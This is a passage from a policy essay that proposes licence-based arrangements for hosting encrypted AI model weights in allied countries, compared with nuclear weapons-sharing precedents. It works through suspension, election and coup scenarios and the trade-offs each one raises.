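The chips run the model only while they have a valid licence. Every day the company extends the licence so that it covers the next 30 days of normal use. The host also receives last year's version of the model, with a licence that always covers the next 12 months.

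| Decision | Choice in the example | Closest nuclear case | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The host, in encrypted form | American bombs in vaults at allied bases | The company does not know who has had access to the machines |
| Who can start them | Both sides together for a new version, then the host alone | Thor's two keys | Staff keep the other side's key for convenience |
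| Who can stop them | The host at once; the company by ending renewals | Permissive action link codes, but with a delay | The company asks for exceptions to the delay |
| Notice before suspension | 30 days, built into the licence | Four months for the Jupiters in Turkey | Renewals arrive late or cover fewer days |
| Updates | The host tests each version before accepting it | Spare parts for Thor | The host's version falls behind the one sold at home |
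| Parliamentary consent | A vote before the host builds the data centre | Canada's Bomarcs | Ministers' public account does not match the text |
| Exit | A replacement runs before the model leaves | Polaris for the Jupiters | The host keeps postponing tests of its fallback |

Supplying encrypted model weights is a compromise between selling online access and handing over an unencrypted copy. The encryption protects the weights only while the chips resist attack. Since current chips may not withstand a highly capable attacker, the company should also station a few of its own staff at the site, as the United States did with its warheads.

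**Starting the model.** If both sides had to approve every restart, a power cut could leave hospitals without the model until somebody abroad responded. Requiring joint approval every time made sense for the Thor missile, which nobody wanted to launch, but it would make a daily service unreliable. In the example, the company and the host approve each new version together, and the host can then restart it alone while the licence lasts.

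The company gives up an instant off-switch. The switch would let it act if it discovered that the model was dangerous, but the host could then lose the model without warning. In return, the host promises to shut the model down if a joint team of testers confirms a serious danger. The company has to trust that promise, as Britain had to trust the United States over the missiles at Greenham Common. The company might accept this risk more readily for last year's model, which is why that version has the longer licence.

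**Giving notice.** A notice period in a contract binds the company, but the company's government could override it. A licence already stored on the chips is harder to override because nobody can recall it. The two governments should still have their own agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

**Updating the model.** Automatic updates would keep the model current but let the company change it without the host's knowledge. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that allies will not adopt a model whose developer can silently reduce its performance. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a move towards giving different countries different versions of the same American systems. The agreement should therefore entitle the host to the version the company's domestic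 customers use, and let it compare the files' digital fingerprints to confirm that the versions match.

Ministers could secretly sign an agreement to share a model, or build the data centre first and hold a vote in parliament later. Each purchase would then make it more expensive for parliament to refuse, as happened with Canada's missiles. Before parliament pays for anything, it should know who can suspend the model, how quickly, and what a fallback would cost. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one fallback, running open or licensed models on national computers, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

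When the United States withdrew its warheads, it could count them. A company that withdraws its model can destroy its keys and remove its chips, but it cannot confirm that no copy of the weights remains. The host needs a replacement that already works. Leicht suggests that European allies could jointly support a smaller developer, such as France's Mistral, as an alternative.

The two sides could test the agreement on last year's model before adding the newest one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements all followed weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

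### If the supplier orders a suspension

Suppose the company's government orders it to stop serving foreigners, as the US government did in June. The company stops renewing the licences and sending updates, but the hospitals notice no change. If the order ends after 18 days, the host never loses the model.

If the order continues, the newest version stops working after 30 days, or after 90 if the host uses it at a third of the normal rate. The agencies can then use last year's version until a year after the order, and an open model after that. Each step down would make it harder to keep up with attackers, but the host would have time to negotiate and to move its most important work first.

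The licence protects the host only from a sudden cut-off. Leicht distinguishes this from two milder risks, that a supplier will keep raising its prices or will give a country less computing power when supplies are short. A host that owns its data centre is fairly safe from the shortage, but the company could still demand much more money for the next version of the model. The company's government could also block sales of new chips or threaten to withdraw troops.

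The delay is also dangerous for the supplier, because for 30 days the host would have the machines and a strong reason to break the encryption before the licence ran out. American officials had a similar worry in 1972 about giving an Asian host notice of a withdrawal. The company should therefore leave its staff at the data centre until the licence expires, even if its government wants them home at once.

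### If the host's government falls

A change of government after an election should be manageable. New ministers who disliked the agreement could switch the model off on their first day, and they would already know the terms for leaving. They might instead demand an unencrypted copy, but the company could refuse and let the licence expire.

A coup would be much worse. Soldiers who seized the data centre could use the newest model for 30 days and last year's for a year. Even if they could not read the weights, they could use the model to look for weaknesses in their opponents' phones or a neighbour's power grid. The company could not stop them remotely, because it would have given up its off-switch to reassure the previous government.

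One remedy would be to let the company's on-site staff erase the keys, the digital equivalent of Harold Agnew's advice to shoot the bomb. But their own government could order them to erase the keys during a trade dispute, so the host would again risk losing the model without warning.

The host could give the emergency stop to its own institutions instead. Each day the data centre's director and a senior judge would separately confirm that the lawful government was still in charge, and the machines would lock if either failed to confirm. Because plotters might threaten them, each would also need a code that looked like a confirmation but locked the machines.

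This could also cut off the hospitals by accident. If each daily confirmation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going missing, accidental shutdowns would happen about twice every three years. Allowing an extra day would prevent most of them, but would also give the plotters an extra day.

The right length for the licence depends on whether a suspension or a coup is the greater danger, given how likely each is and how much harm it would do. A long licence is a bad choice if a coup would do more than ten times as much harm as a suspension, even if a suspension is ten times as likely. NATO membership does not rule out a coup, since Turkey had one in 1960 and an attempted one in 2016.

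After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the Americans at Incirlik could check that their bombs were still in the vaults. A company returning to its data centre after a coup could not rule out theft this way, because the weights would still be there even if someone had copied them. If it could not rule out a copy, it would have to assume that criminals and hostile governments might soon have the model too.
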